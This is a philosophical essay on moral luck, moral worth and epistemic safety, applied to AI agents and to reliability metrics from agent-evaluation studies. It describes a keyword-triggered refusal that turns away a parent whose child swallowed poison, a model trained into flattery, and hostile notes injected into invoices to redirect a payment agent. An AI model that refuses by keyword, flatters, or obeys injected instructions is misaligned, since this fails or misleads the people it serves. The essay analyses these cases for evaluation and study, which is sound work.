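Judging people by their intentions instead of their results does not eliminate luck, since the man in Argentina never had the chance to form a collaborator's intentions. Judging him by what he would have done in Germany does not eliminate it either, because that depends on his character, which he did not choose. Nagel thought the scope for moral judgment shrinks in this way "to an extensionless point".

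An AI agent chooses neither its training nor its tasks, so a strict control principle leaves nothing in it to judge. If Nagel is right, the same is true of people. Many philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism answer that people have enough control if they can recognise good reasons and act on them, however they got that ability. An AI agent might also have this kind of control, if control is understood functionally.

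### Whether luck changes what people deserve

Some philosophers keep the control principle and try to explain away our harsher judgments. They argue that luck changes our evidence about a person but not what the person deserves. We rarely know how firmly somebody intended to kill, and a completed murder is some evidence of a serious plan. If we knew that both gunmen were equally determined, we would no longer want to treat them differently. Norvin Richards extended the argument to circumstances. He held that if the man in Argentina would have done what the collaborator did, he deserves the same judgment, but that we are seldom entitled to treat him that way because our best evidence of what people would do is what they have done.

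Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery support part of this argument. Participants who compared two stories that differed only in their outcome tended to blame both characters equally. Participants who read only one story gave more blame when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the person in the harmful story had been more negligent. They seem to have inferred carelessness from harm, which would also help to explain outcome bias. The argument is hard to extend to character, though, because a coward did not choose to be a coward, even if his conduct is excellent evidence of his cowardice.

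Zimmerman defends a more radical version. He distinguishes how many things a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. In his view, a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one is not, but both are equally responsible. In one of his cases, George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but Georg is deaf and did not hear the insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as responsible as George, even though there is nothing Georg is responsible for. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated society and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with the Nazis, but she hardly seems as culpable as someone who did.

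Other philosophers accept moral luck and reject the control principle. Michael Moore points out that we feel more guilt when we cause harm and more resentment when others do. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka accepts this only for people who could have avoided blame altogether. A careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, but a reckless driver takes an avoidable risk and is more to blame if harm results.

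Robert Hartman argues that if we accept that luck in circumstances can affect how blameworthy someone is, we must accept that luck in results can too. He imagines three would-be killers. Sneezy sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, though they differ only by luck, and that by analogy Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. His critics can reply that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally to blame. This seems right, because Sneezy had already formed the plan and was trying to carry it out, whereas the man in Argentina had planned nothing.

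### If an AI system cannot be blamed

If AI systems cannot deserve blame, then the dispute between Zimmerman and Moore does not apply to them, and neither do questions about guilt and punishment. The dispute still applies to the people who deploy them. If two companies release the same carelessly tested agent and only one company's agent does damage, the companies are in much the same position as the two drunk drivers.

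The argument about evidence still holds, because it concerns what we can learn from one result. It is also easier to apply to agents than to people. A tester can order the holiday-booking copy of the model to hide a safety fault and see whether it obeys, whereas nobody can go back and send the man in Argentina to Germany to see what he would have done.

Part of David Enoch's defence of the control principle also holds. He compares moral judgment to judging a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the probabilities she had, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we care about such assessments because how well someone acted in her circumstances predicts her future conduct better than a single result does. An operator has the same reason to ask how an agent arrived at a harmless result.

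We can also call a trait bad without blaming anyone for having it. Philosophers draw this distinction for people whose upbringing made them cruel, and it fits a model that learned to flatter during training. The model did not choose its training, but its readiness to praise dangerous plans is still a defect.

### The honest shopkeeper

Luck raises a similar problem about praise. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Philosophers say that he does the right thing but his action lacks moral worth, which Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defines as the extent to which someone deserves praise or blame for an action. Moral worth is separate from whether the action was right, so two people who give the same sum to Oxfam may deserve different amounts of praise if one gives from compassion and the other purely because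 an accountant urged it.

The shopkeeper seems to act rightly by accident, and this would be true even if greed were reliable. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit lead reliably to right action. Even there, the shopkeeper would be like someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, agrees that no amount of reliability would earn the shopkeeper credit. A method can therefore be safe without giving the actions it produces any moral worth.

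Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that, to do the right thing for the right reason, the shopkeeper must act on the features that make the action right, for example that overcharging would cheat his customers. Sliwa (2016) and Zoë Johnson King hold that he must charge fair prices because doing so is right. Sliwa requires him to know that it is right. Johnson King requires only that he does the right thing deliberately. Tal and Tierney (2023) explain in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* that he can do this without that knowledge.

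The two camps disagree about Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that this is stealing and therefore wrong. Arpaly argues that during their time together Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and that he acts on this perception without realising its moral importance. She thinks he deserves praise, while the other camp thinks he doesn't, since it requires people to act because the action is right.

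The objection to Arpaly and Markovits is that good-hearted motives can easily lead people astray. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow 2019) illustrates this with a case adapted from Barbara Herman. Someone sees an artist struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and helps, simply wanting to be helpful. The same wish might have led that person to help an art thief. Wanting to do what is right can also lead people astray. In one of Singh's cases, Simon helps a friend move house because it is the right thing to do, but he believes that an act is right if it benefits one's friends and harms one's enemies.

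Singh's proposal combines the two views. A person deserves credit for a right action if the considerations that make it right move her to act, and they move her because she takes them to be enough to make it right. On this view, Simon deserves no credit, and neither does Anna, who cares deeply about telling the truth and not at all about her friend's feelings. Anna tells her friend a painful truth, which is the right choice on balance, but she doesn't weigh the pain. Tal and Tierney also think both kinds of motive matter. They argue from wrong actions, where both kinds seem to affect how much blame a person deserves.

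### Whether other circumstances count

The complaint about the art thief concerns something that did not happen. Isserow shows that such complaints bring two common intuitions into conflict. One is that praiseworthy actions are never right by accident. The other is that only a person's actual conduct and motives count, so what she would have done in other circumstances is irrelevant.

1. Critics say that a helpful person acts rightly only by accident, because the same motive could have led to a wrong action.
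2. They are assuming that an action is right non-accidentally only if it is robust, meaning that the person's motives would also have produced right actions in other circumstances.
3. But then her credit depends on what she would have done in situations that never arose, which the second intuition rules out.

Sliwa's requirement of moral knowledge does not avoid the problem, because a person who knows that an action is right could not easily have been mistaken about it. The requirement also makes praise very hard to earn. Isserow imagines John, who sees a child drowning and is unsure whether his duties to himself permit the risk. He is slightly more confident that he ought to save her than that he ought not to, so he dives in and saves her. John did not know that this was right, but it would be harsh to deny him credit.

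Isserow concludes that credit does not require robustness. She imagines diving into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It doesn't matter that she would have stayed on the bank if she had owned a Great Dane. It does seem to matter if she would have stayed there with nobody watching, but only because this reveals that she wanted applause. What she would have done is relevant only as evidence of her motive. Isserow instead requires a person to act from a concern for what is right, or for what makes it right, and to do so competently, which means having justified beliefs about what one is doing. Someone who sincerely wants to do her duty, and tosses a coin to find out whether it includes giving to famine relief, has the required concern but lacks competence.

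Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, defends robustness. If hunger, irritability or a forgotten banking password would have stopped someone from donating, the donation owes more to luck than to generosity. Fearnley's test covers only normal circumstances, not all nearby ones. If Aisha runs a marathon for charity, it doesn't count against her that she would have given up if she had broken her ankle at the start. But a politician who volunteers at a food bank partly from compassion and partly for the publicity deserves no credit if she would have stayed at home whenever volunteering did not suit her career, because hostile coverage is normal for politicians.

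The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fearnley also treats other circumstances as a way to measure the strength of the actual motive. Isserow seems right that these circumstances matter as evidence, and her two versions of the rescue show that some changes are better evidence than others. Removing the audience tests the motive, while making the dog heavier mostly tests the rescuer's physical ability. Similarly, if an agent refuses a harmful request in English but grants it in a language it barely understands, the tester may have learned more about its grasp of that language than about why it refused in English.

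### Knowing how to respond to a reason

Someone can act on the right consideration and still misunderstand it. Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, gives the case of Lucy, who takes her children to school because she promised her partner that she would. She has a work meeting at the same time, but it is unimportant, so keeping the promise is right. Lucy, however, believes that even minor meetings outweigh promises to her family, unless keeping the promise would also make her happy. Today it happens to make her happy. She acted on the promise, which is also what made her action right, but she misjudges its weight so badly that she got it right by accident.

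Cunningham thinks the usual description of Huck has the same flaw, because Huck believes that Miss Watson's ownership of Jim outweighs the fact that Jim is a person. A more reflective Huck might decide that helping Jim breaks the rules of morality, but that Jim's being a person is a decisive reason to help him anyway. He would weigh that reason correctly but mislabel it. Cunningham would give this Huck credit, even though Huck does not believe that his action is morally right.

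On Cunningham's view, a person deserves credit for an action if they know the fact that makes it right and, in acting on that fact, use their knowledge of how to respond to reasons of that type. Mary deserves credit if she hears her neighbour cry for help and rushes round because she knows what to do when someone is in need, but Steve does not if he goes because he wants people to see him helping. The know-how can be imperfect, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still lose control on rough ground.

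Cunningham uses a case to show that this know-how is more than a reliable habit of responding correctly. Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and sets off to help. John is a masochist who has chosen the pain, so he needs no help. A second housemate, Tom, hears her coming and shoots John with a pellet gun, so John does need help by the time she arrives. Tom always plays such tricks, so Daisy's habit reliably produces the right response, but her decision is still correct only by luck. Cunningham's answer is that nobody exercises know-how without succeeding, just as a pianist who fails to get through a fugue has not displayed her knowledge of how to play it. When Daisy set off there was no reason to help, so she was not yet responding correctly to anything. This gives the right verdict, but only because exercising know-how is defined as requiring success. A tester checking whether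 an agent has such know-how would still have to start by finding out how reliably it responds to reasons of that type.

### A refusal triggered by a keyword

A user asks an assistant how to poison a neighbour's dog without leaving any trace. The assistant refuses because it refuses every message that contains the word "poison". The refusal is right because an answer would help kill the dog, and that would be true however the user worded the request. Under the same rule, the assistant turns away a parent whose child has swallowed rat poison and answers a user who asks what to mix into a dog's food so that the animal never wakes up.

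On all the rival accounts, the assistant is in the shopkeeper's position. It fails Arpaly's test because the word it responded to did not make the refusal right. It lacked the concern for right and wrong that Sliwa and Johnson King require, and it has no know-how about reasons to prevent harm. On Isserow's view, its treatment of the parent only helps to reveal what produced the refusal and does not itself disqualify the assistant.

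Now suppose the assistant works on a forum where the users who type the word are exactly those planning harm. It never makes a mistake there, but its refusals have no more moral worth than before. An operator who cares only about results might reasonably keep using the assistant as long as the users' vocabulary stays the same.

Other assistants might refuse the same request on different grounds.

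- One treats the word as a warning sign, reads the rest of the message and refuses because the dog would die. The word is its evidence and the harm is its reason, so it passes Arpaly's test.
- Another refuses because its operator's policy forbids such requests. If it treats the policy as the whole of morality, it resembles Simon, and it would give the instructions if the policy had left out animals.
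- A third refuses because of the harm to the dog, but it would let a polite user's convenience outweigh that harm, and this user happened to be rude. Like Lucy, it acts on the right consideration and gives it the wrong weight.

Someone who thinks no AI system can deserve praise can still draw these distinctions, because what caused a refusal is a question of fact. The replies alone may not be enough to show the cause, since all four assistants could write that they cannot help anyone hurt an animal, and an assistant's explanation may not match what produced its answer. A tester can learn more by resending the request without the word "poison" and then sending a harmless request that contains it.

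## Safe action and how to test for it

A tester who resends a request without the word "poison" wants to know what the assistant would have done if the case had been slightly different. Philosophers of knowledge ask the same kind of question to decide which true beliefs are lucky. Their two main tests are called sensitivity and safety, and many now prefer safety.

### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick made sensitivity a condition of knowledge in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. To apply the test, we imagine that the belief is false, changing as little else as possible, and ask whether the person would still hold it. The man with the stopped clock would, because the hands would point to the same time whenever he looked. The refund agent would too, because its file would still have listed 30 days if the limit for this product had been 14.

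Sensitivity excludes these lucky successes, but it also seems to exclude some knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone sitting in a coffee shop who believes she is there. Her belief is sensitive, because if she had gone to the office, she would have noticed. If she is in a coffee shop, she is not at home in bed having a lifelike dream about one. But if she were having that dream, she would still believe she wasn't. So if knowledge requires sensitivity, she knows she is in the coffee shop but can't know she isn't dreaming in bed, even though she can deduce the second from the first. Some defenders of sensitivity accept this result because they think nobody can know that such sceptical possibilities are false.

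Jonathan Vogel's golf example is harder to accept. One hole at the Masters tournament is 240 yards long, and 72 players will attempt it in the first round. We know that not all of them will get a hole in one. But if they were all about to, we would still believe that they wouldn't, so our belief is not sensitive.

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard replaced sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. More formally, a belief in p on basis B is safe if and only if p is true in every nearby possible world in which the person believes p on basis B. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and it is nearby if it differs little from the actual world.

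To test a belief for sensitivity, we consider the closest situation in which it is false, however remote. We can ignore remote situations when we test for safety, so the belief about the golfers is safe. The man with the clock still fails the safety test, because he could easily have looked a minute earlier and believed at 11.59 that it was noon. The refund agent also fails, because the customer could easily have returned something from another category.

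Some philosophers require the belief to be true in all nearby worlds, and others in nearly all. Peter Murphy used a variant of the fake-barn case to show that the stricter version can conflict with the principle that deduction extends knowledge.

### From belief to action

An action is safe if the method behind it would also give a correct result in nearly all nearby cases. The definition has to cover everything the method would do, including actions other than the one it produced. Suppose an agent approves refunds up to day 5 and refuses them all after that. It would wrongly refuse every customer who returned something on day 10, but its method would look safe if we counted only its approvals, because it never approves a refund wrongly.

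A justified action can be unsafe, as the refund was if the stale file carried no warning. An action can also be safe without being justified. Suppose a server's administrator puts "old" in the names of exactly those folders that nobody needs. An agent that deletes folders because of that word will not make mistakes on this server, but its deletions are reckless unless it has some reason to trust the names.

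### How finely to describe the method

To judge whether an action is safe, we compare cases in which the agent uses the same method, so the result depends on how we describe that method. The refund agent's method never fails if we describe it as "reading this file for products in the fifth category". If we describe it as "reading a file and acting on it", it covers nearly everything the agent does, and mistakes in unrelated tasks could make its refunds look unsafe. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Zhao explains in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that a narrow description may let lucky beliefs count as knowledge, while a broad one makes it very difficult to know anything.

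Sven Bernecker's example shows that whether a belief is safe can depend on how we describe the method that produced it. Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and he tells her it was a tie, which he knows to be true. He could easily have told her the score instead, and the fans in this bar are often wrong about scores, although they are reliable about who won. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie. But if her method was believing whatever a customer said about the match, she could easily have ended up with a false belief. Defenders of safety can reply that her method was believing a customer who said it was a tie. Zhao doubts that this debate can get far without an agreed rule for describing methods.

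Testers of AI agents can settle part of the problem by deciding what to hold fixed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) holds the agent's configuration fixed and varies the task. The configuration consists of the model, its environment setup and its harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and retries.

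The tester still has to decide whether the refund agent's file belongs to the method. If the tester holds the stale file fixed and varies the product, the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the tester also varies the file, and one file in twenty is out of date as before, the agent succeeds 96 per cent of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96).

The stale file will probably still be there tomorrow, so 20 per cent is the better guide to the next 26-day return. The higher figure describes the agent's general habit of trusting policy files and helps explain why relying on this one seemed reasonable.

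### Answers that could not have been wrong

Some beliefs pass the safety test no matter how badly the person reached them. In an example of Pritchard's, Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces numbers at random, and gets 156. He is lucky to get the right answer, but 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so his belief that it is 156 isn't false in any nearby world.

Pritchard solves this by counting every belief that Mathema could easily have formed on the same basis. Mathema could easily have believed that 12 × 13 is 157, so his actual belief is unsafe. Williamson also counts beliefs in similar propositions formed on a similar basis. One way to set the limit is to count only propositions that answer the same question, such as "What is 12 times 13?"

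That restriction would miss some faults in agents. Suppose someone asks an agent whether any customer has ever paid a negative price. The agent runs a broken database query that always returns an empty list, and reports that nobody has. The shop's software makes negative prices impossible, so the answer is correct and will be correct every time the question is repeated. To expose the fault, the tester has to ask a nearby question, such as how many customers paid more than $100. The query will return an empty list again, and the answer will be wrong.

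Zhao argues that no choice of nearby questions gives the right result in every case. In one example, Roger's friend Novak works for MI6 and is reliable about everything except whether the agency keeps human brains in vats. Novak falsely believes that it does, and to protect the secret he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger's belief is true by luck, but it could not easily have been false, because the technology doesn't exist. Novak's answers to other questions about MI6 would also have been true.

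We could count Roger's belief as unsafe by including what he might have believed about Novak's own opinion, since Novak would have lied about that too. But Zhao compares Roger's case with that of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately. Her pupils seem to learn the facts from her, although they could easily have formed the false belief that she accepts evolution herself. If mistakes about the speaker's opinion make a belief unsafe, Stella's pupils don't know what she taught them.

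In the blog post *Epistemic luck*, Schwarz suggests that a true belief is lucky if it depends on a false assumption and the person's evidence would no longer support the belief once we take into account that the assumption is false. Suppose a nineteenth-century astronomer uses Newton's laws to predict that two asteroids will not collide. They don't, but the laws give the wrong paths, and the real reason they miss each other involves general relativity. The prediction may be true in all nearby worlds, yet the astronomer didn't know that the asteroids would miss each other, so Schwarz argues against explaining this kind of luck in terms of nearby worlds.

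The refund agent's assumption is that the file is current. Once we know it isn't, the chance that a random product has a 30-day limit is one in five, which is also the agent's success rate across the categories. Schwarz's test has the advantage of working when the answer could not have been different. But to use it on an agent, a tester first has to find out which assumptions the agent relied on, which isn't necessary when trying nearby cases.

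### Lottery tickets

In Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery, your ticket loses in nearly all nearby worlds, so your belief that it will lose is safe if a safe belief only has to be true in nearly all of them. If they and many other philosophers are right that you don't know before the draw that your ticket will lose, this version of safety is too weak.

Defenders of the stricter version reply that a world can be unlikely and still be nearby. Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, explains that your lottery ticket would win if just a few balls came out differently. The world in which it wins is therefore very similar to the actual one, and your belief that it will lose is unsafe because a single nearby world in which you are wrong is enough to make it so.

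Ochoa then invents a lottery to which this reply doesn't apply. On each of an astronomical number of planets, a process lasting nearly five thousand years determines one digit of the winning number. On one of them, fungus has to grow into the shape of a digit on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres. A ticket that differs from the winning number in every digit could have won only if events on every planet had gone differently. The possible worlds where it wins are therefore very distant, so the belief that it will lose is safe even on the strict version. But its owner, Annie, has only the odds as evidence, and she seems to know no more than the owner of an ordinary ticket. Ochoa concludes that either this kind of luck is not a lack of safety, or beliefs about lottery tickets are not true by luck.

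Testers can measure how often an agent fails more easily than how similar two possible worlds are. A practical test therefore has to treat "could easily have happened" as largely a matter of probability, and to require correct action in "nearly all" cases. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm each failure does. An operator might accept one wrong refund in a hundred, but not one wrongly deleted database in a hundred.

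### Turning the definition into an estimate

A tester can estimate the safety of an action as follows.

1. List the nearby cases, meaning situations that could easily have arisen instead.
2. Give each case a weight for how easily it could have arisen, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Run the agent in each case, multiply its success rate there by the weight, and add up the results.

With weights w and success rates p, the estimate is

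w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time on a task that makes up three-quarters of cases, and 80 per cent of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35 per cent, whereas the unweighted average of the two rates is 50 per cent.

The refund agent's five categories are equally common, so each has a weight of 0.2. For a 26-day return, the agent is always right in one category and always wrong in the other four, so the estimate is 20 per cent. If the tester instead repeats the original order, every refund will be correct, whether there are ten runs or a thousand. Repetition shows the effect of random variation in the agent and its surroundings, but the stale file is the same in every run and is always right for this order.

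Repeated runs can even favour the worse agent. Suppose a second agent reads the current policy, but in three runs out of ten it misreads a 26-day return as a 36-day return and refuses the refund. In the four categories with a 14-day limit, refusing is correct anyway. On average, the two agents would score as follows.

| Agent | Original order, 10 runs | 26-day return in every category, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
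| Reads the stale file | 10 correct | 10 correct |
| Reads the current policy but sometimes misreads the date | 7 correct | 47 correct |

The estimate also depends on which returns the tester includes. The stale file causes no mistakes before day 15, when every category still allows a refund, or after day 30, when none does. Suppose 70 per cent of returns arrive by day 14, 25 per cent between days 15 and 30, and 5 per cent later. Across all returns, the agent is right in 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 80 per cent of cases. An operator deciding whether to leave the agent running for another week needs this figure, but someone asking whether this particular refund was lucky should look at other returns around day 26.

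### Choosing and weighting the nearby cases

Testers can produce nearby cases by altering an existing task. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes two kinds of change used to train agents on computer tasks. The first keeps the instruction but changes the starting state, for example by closing a document or leaving old values in the output file. The second keeps the starting state but changes a value in the instruction, such as a date, a count or a file name. These variants expose fixed values that an agent has copied from one version of the task. The same changes could help a tester check whether an earlier success depended on such a value.

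An altered task can have a different correct answer, and a tester who overlooks this will mark the agent wrongly. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, use the example of an agent that must pay an invoice to payee A. If someone adds a note telling the agent to pay B, the correct payee is still A and the altered invoice still tests the original task, but changing the trusted payee record to B changes the task. They propose checking four things before the agent runs: that the altered case is well formed, that the rules of the test allow the change, that the task is still the same, and that the agent can still complete it.

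Similarity of wording is a poor substitute for these checks. Shahriyar and colleagues scored the same 14,336 stored runs under several rules for deciding which altered cases to count. Some rules used embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that similar texts lie close together. These rules accepted 75 to 100 per cent of the changes that altered the task, such as swapping the payee, but rejected 24 to 45 per cent of the valid hostile notes. Adding a note to an invoice moved its embedding further from the original than replacing the payee did. Under one of these rules, the model Mistral seemed vulnerable to attack on all 64 test tasks, but valid attacks had succeeded on only 26.

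Their checks test how an agent copes with changes around a single task, so they exclude payee swaps. A safety test needs some cases in which the correct answer changes, because the refund agent's error appears only when the category changes. The tester has to work out the new correct answer for each case and mark the agent against it.

The weights are often harder to justify than the cases. A shop can take them from its order history, but a general assistant may have no such record, because people can ask it for anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers normally define reliability for a known set of demands and operating conditions, and that AI agents have no fixed set of demands. When the weights are uncertain, it helps to report the success rate for each case as well as the average.

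An average success rate can rise while the rates on some tasks fall, even when the weights are sound. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's performance on 104 banking support tasks before and after further training. Its average success rate rose from 48 to 62 per cent, but its observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

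- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a pass@5 of 99.97 per cent and a pass^5 of 33 per cent. Pass@k is more useful when somebody can recognise a good attempt and discard the failures, as with drafts of a computer program. It would be misleading for refunds, because the shop pays for every mistake. A customer who makes one request cares about pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

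Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate both measures from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. If 8 out of 10 attempts succeed, there are 56 ways to choose five successes and 252 to choose any five attempts, so pass^5 is about 22 per cent. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once.

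In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured both quantities in 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran each agent ten times on every task.

| Agent | At least one success in 5 | Average for 1 attempt | Success in all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4 per cent chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 88 per cent of tasks, and all five times on only 0.5 per cent. The actual figures are much closer together because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Because success rates vary between tasks, testers have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging.

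One success on a task is therefore weak evidence of a dependable method. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that attempted a set of tasks five times. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

### How much a few runs can show

Ten successes out of ten leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's true success rate. An agent that succeeds 74 per cent of the time would produce such a streak about one time in twenty. An agent that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would produce five successes out of five about as often. To rule out a success rate below 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need 299 successes in a row.

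A common formula for the margin of error hides this, because it gives zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a margin of zero does not mean the true probability is exactly one or zero. In high-risk fields, repeated trials alone may never be enough. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues, and confirming that directly would take billions of hours of testing.

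Extra runs also can't replace extra cases. Suppose a tester chooses M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each one N times. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + average variance of one run ÷ N) ÷ M.

More repeats reduce only the part divided by N. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score was 48 per cent, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small. The formula is also valid only if the tasks represent the population. If all of them involve products from the fifth category, no number of runs will reveal that the policy file is stale.

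Scores on whole benchmarks also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the gap between an agent's best and worst single-run scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points might be chance. Scores still varied when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change a word, and the runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

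### Consistency and robustness in fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 simulated airline customer service tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

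Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups. They used "safety" to mean limiting harm, which is unrelated to the sense in "safe belief".

| Group | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
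| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions, a similar order of actions and a similar cost | Outcome consistency was low for all models; agents chose similar kinds of action but in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new formats and rephrased instructions | Most models handled faults and formats well; the effect of rephrasing varied widely |
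| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | Confidence matched success rates better in newer models; on GAIA they were no better at telling which answers were wrong |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how much harm results | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

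Overall reliability, which combined the first three groups, improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. These results come from one harness per benchmark, and newer models may do better.

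Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency by taking an agent's success rate p on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With only five runs, the score tends to be slightly too high, since an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. An early preprint miscalculated consistency, so its figures may differ from those in the 2026 conference paper.

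Consistent failure gets full marks by design. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its operator can keep those tasks away from it. But a high score can also mean that the agent fails almost everything. On GAIA's harder questions, some models became more consistent, probably because they failed nearly every time.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If rephrasing reduces accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.75. An agent with 20 per cent accuracy under both normal and changed conditions scores 1.

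The refund agent would score a perfect 1 on both measures. Its outcomes are consistent because its success rate is 100 per cent in one category and 0 per cent in the other four. It is robust to rephrasing because it reads the same file and makes the same decision however the customer words the request. Its 20 per cent accuracy and misplaced confidence would reveal the problem, but only if the benchmark included orders from the four categories where it fails. Rephrasing a request and changing a date format deliberately leave the facts unchanged, so these tests can't show what happens when a source is wrong.

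### Why runs of the same task differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, one agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 per cent of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 per cent. The paper examines three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan.

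Removing the randomness from the models' word choice had mixed effects. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18 per cent for OpenCUA and from 15 to 20.5 per cent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22 to 17 per cent for a version of Qwen. Making each agent follow a fixed plan written before its first attempt did not consistently help either.

Three stronger models took part in the other experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each solved in all three attempts.

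| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice after earlier attempts | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |
| Original instructions, with feedback and up to five retries | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Cosmetic changes significantly reduced reliability only for Claude. Clearer instructions helped all three models, which suggests that some of the original successes involved a different kind of luck, in guessing what the user wanted. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, even an agent that carries out the task carefully may pass because it happened to choose that reading.

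The researchers used the grading scripts to help write the clearer instructions, although they tried not to make the tasks trivial. The simulated user who gave feedback could also see how the grader had judged each failed attempt. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling agents how their work would be graded. Still, feedback that explained the mismatch worked better than telling the agent only that it had failed and letting it retry. Kimi solved 63.4 per cent of tasks every time with explanations, compared with 49.6 per cent with retries alone.

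Plans based on earlier attempts helped GPT-5 the most. Claude became significantly less reliable after the first round of planning, then recovered most of the loss after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this was because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, and the system that reviewed its attempts missed changes the code had made out of sight.

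## Whether the agent acted on grounds that support the action

Suppose the refund agent has the current policy open, the policy allows 30 days for the product, and the customer has sent an angry message. If the agent approves the refund because the customer is angry, and would have done so under any policy, it acted on the customer's anger even though the policy gave it a good reason to approve the refund.

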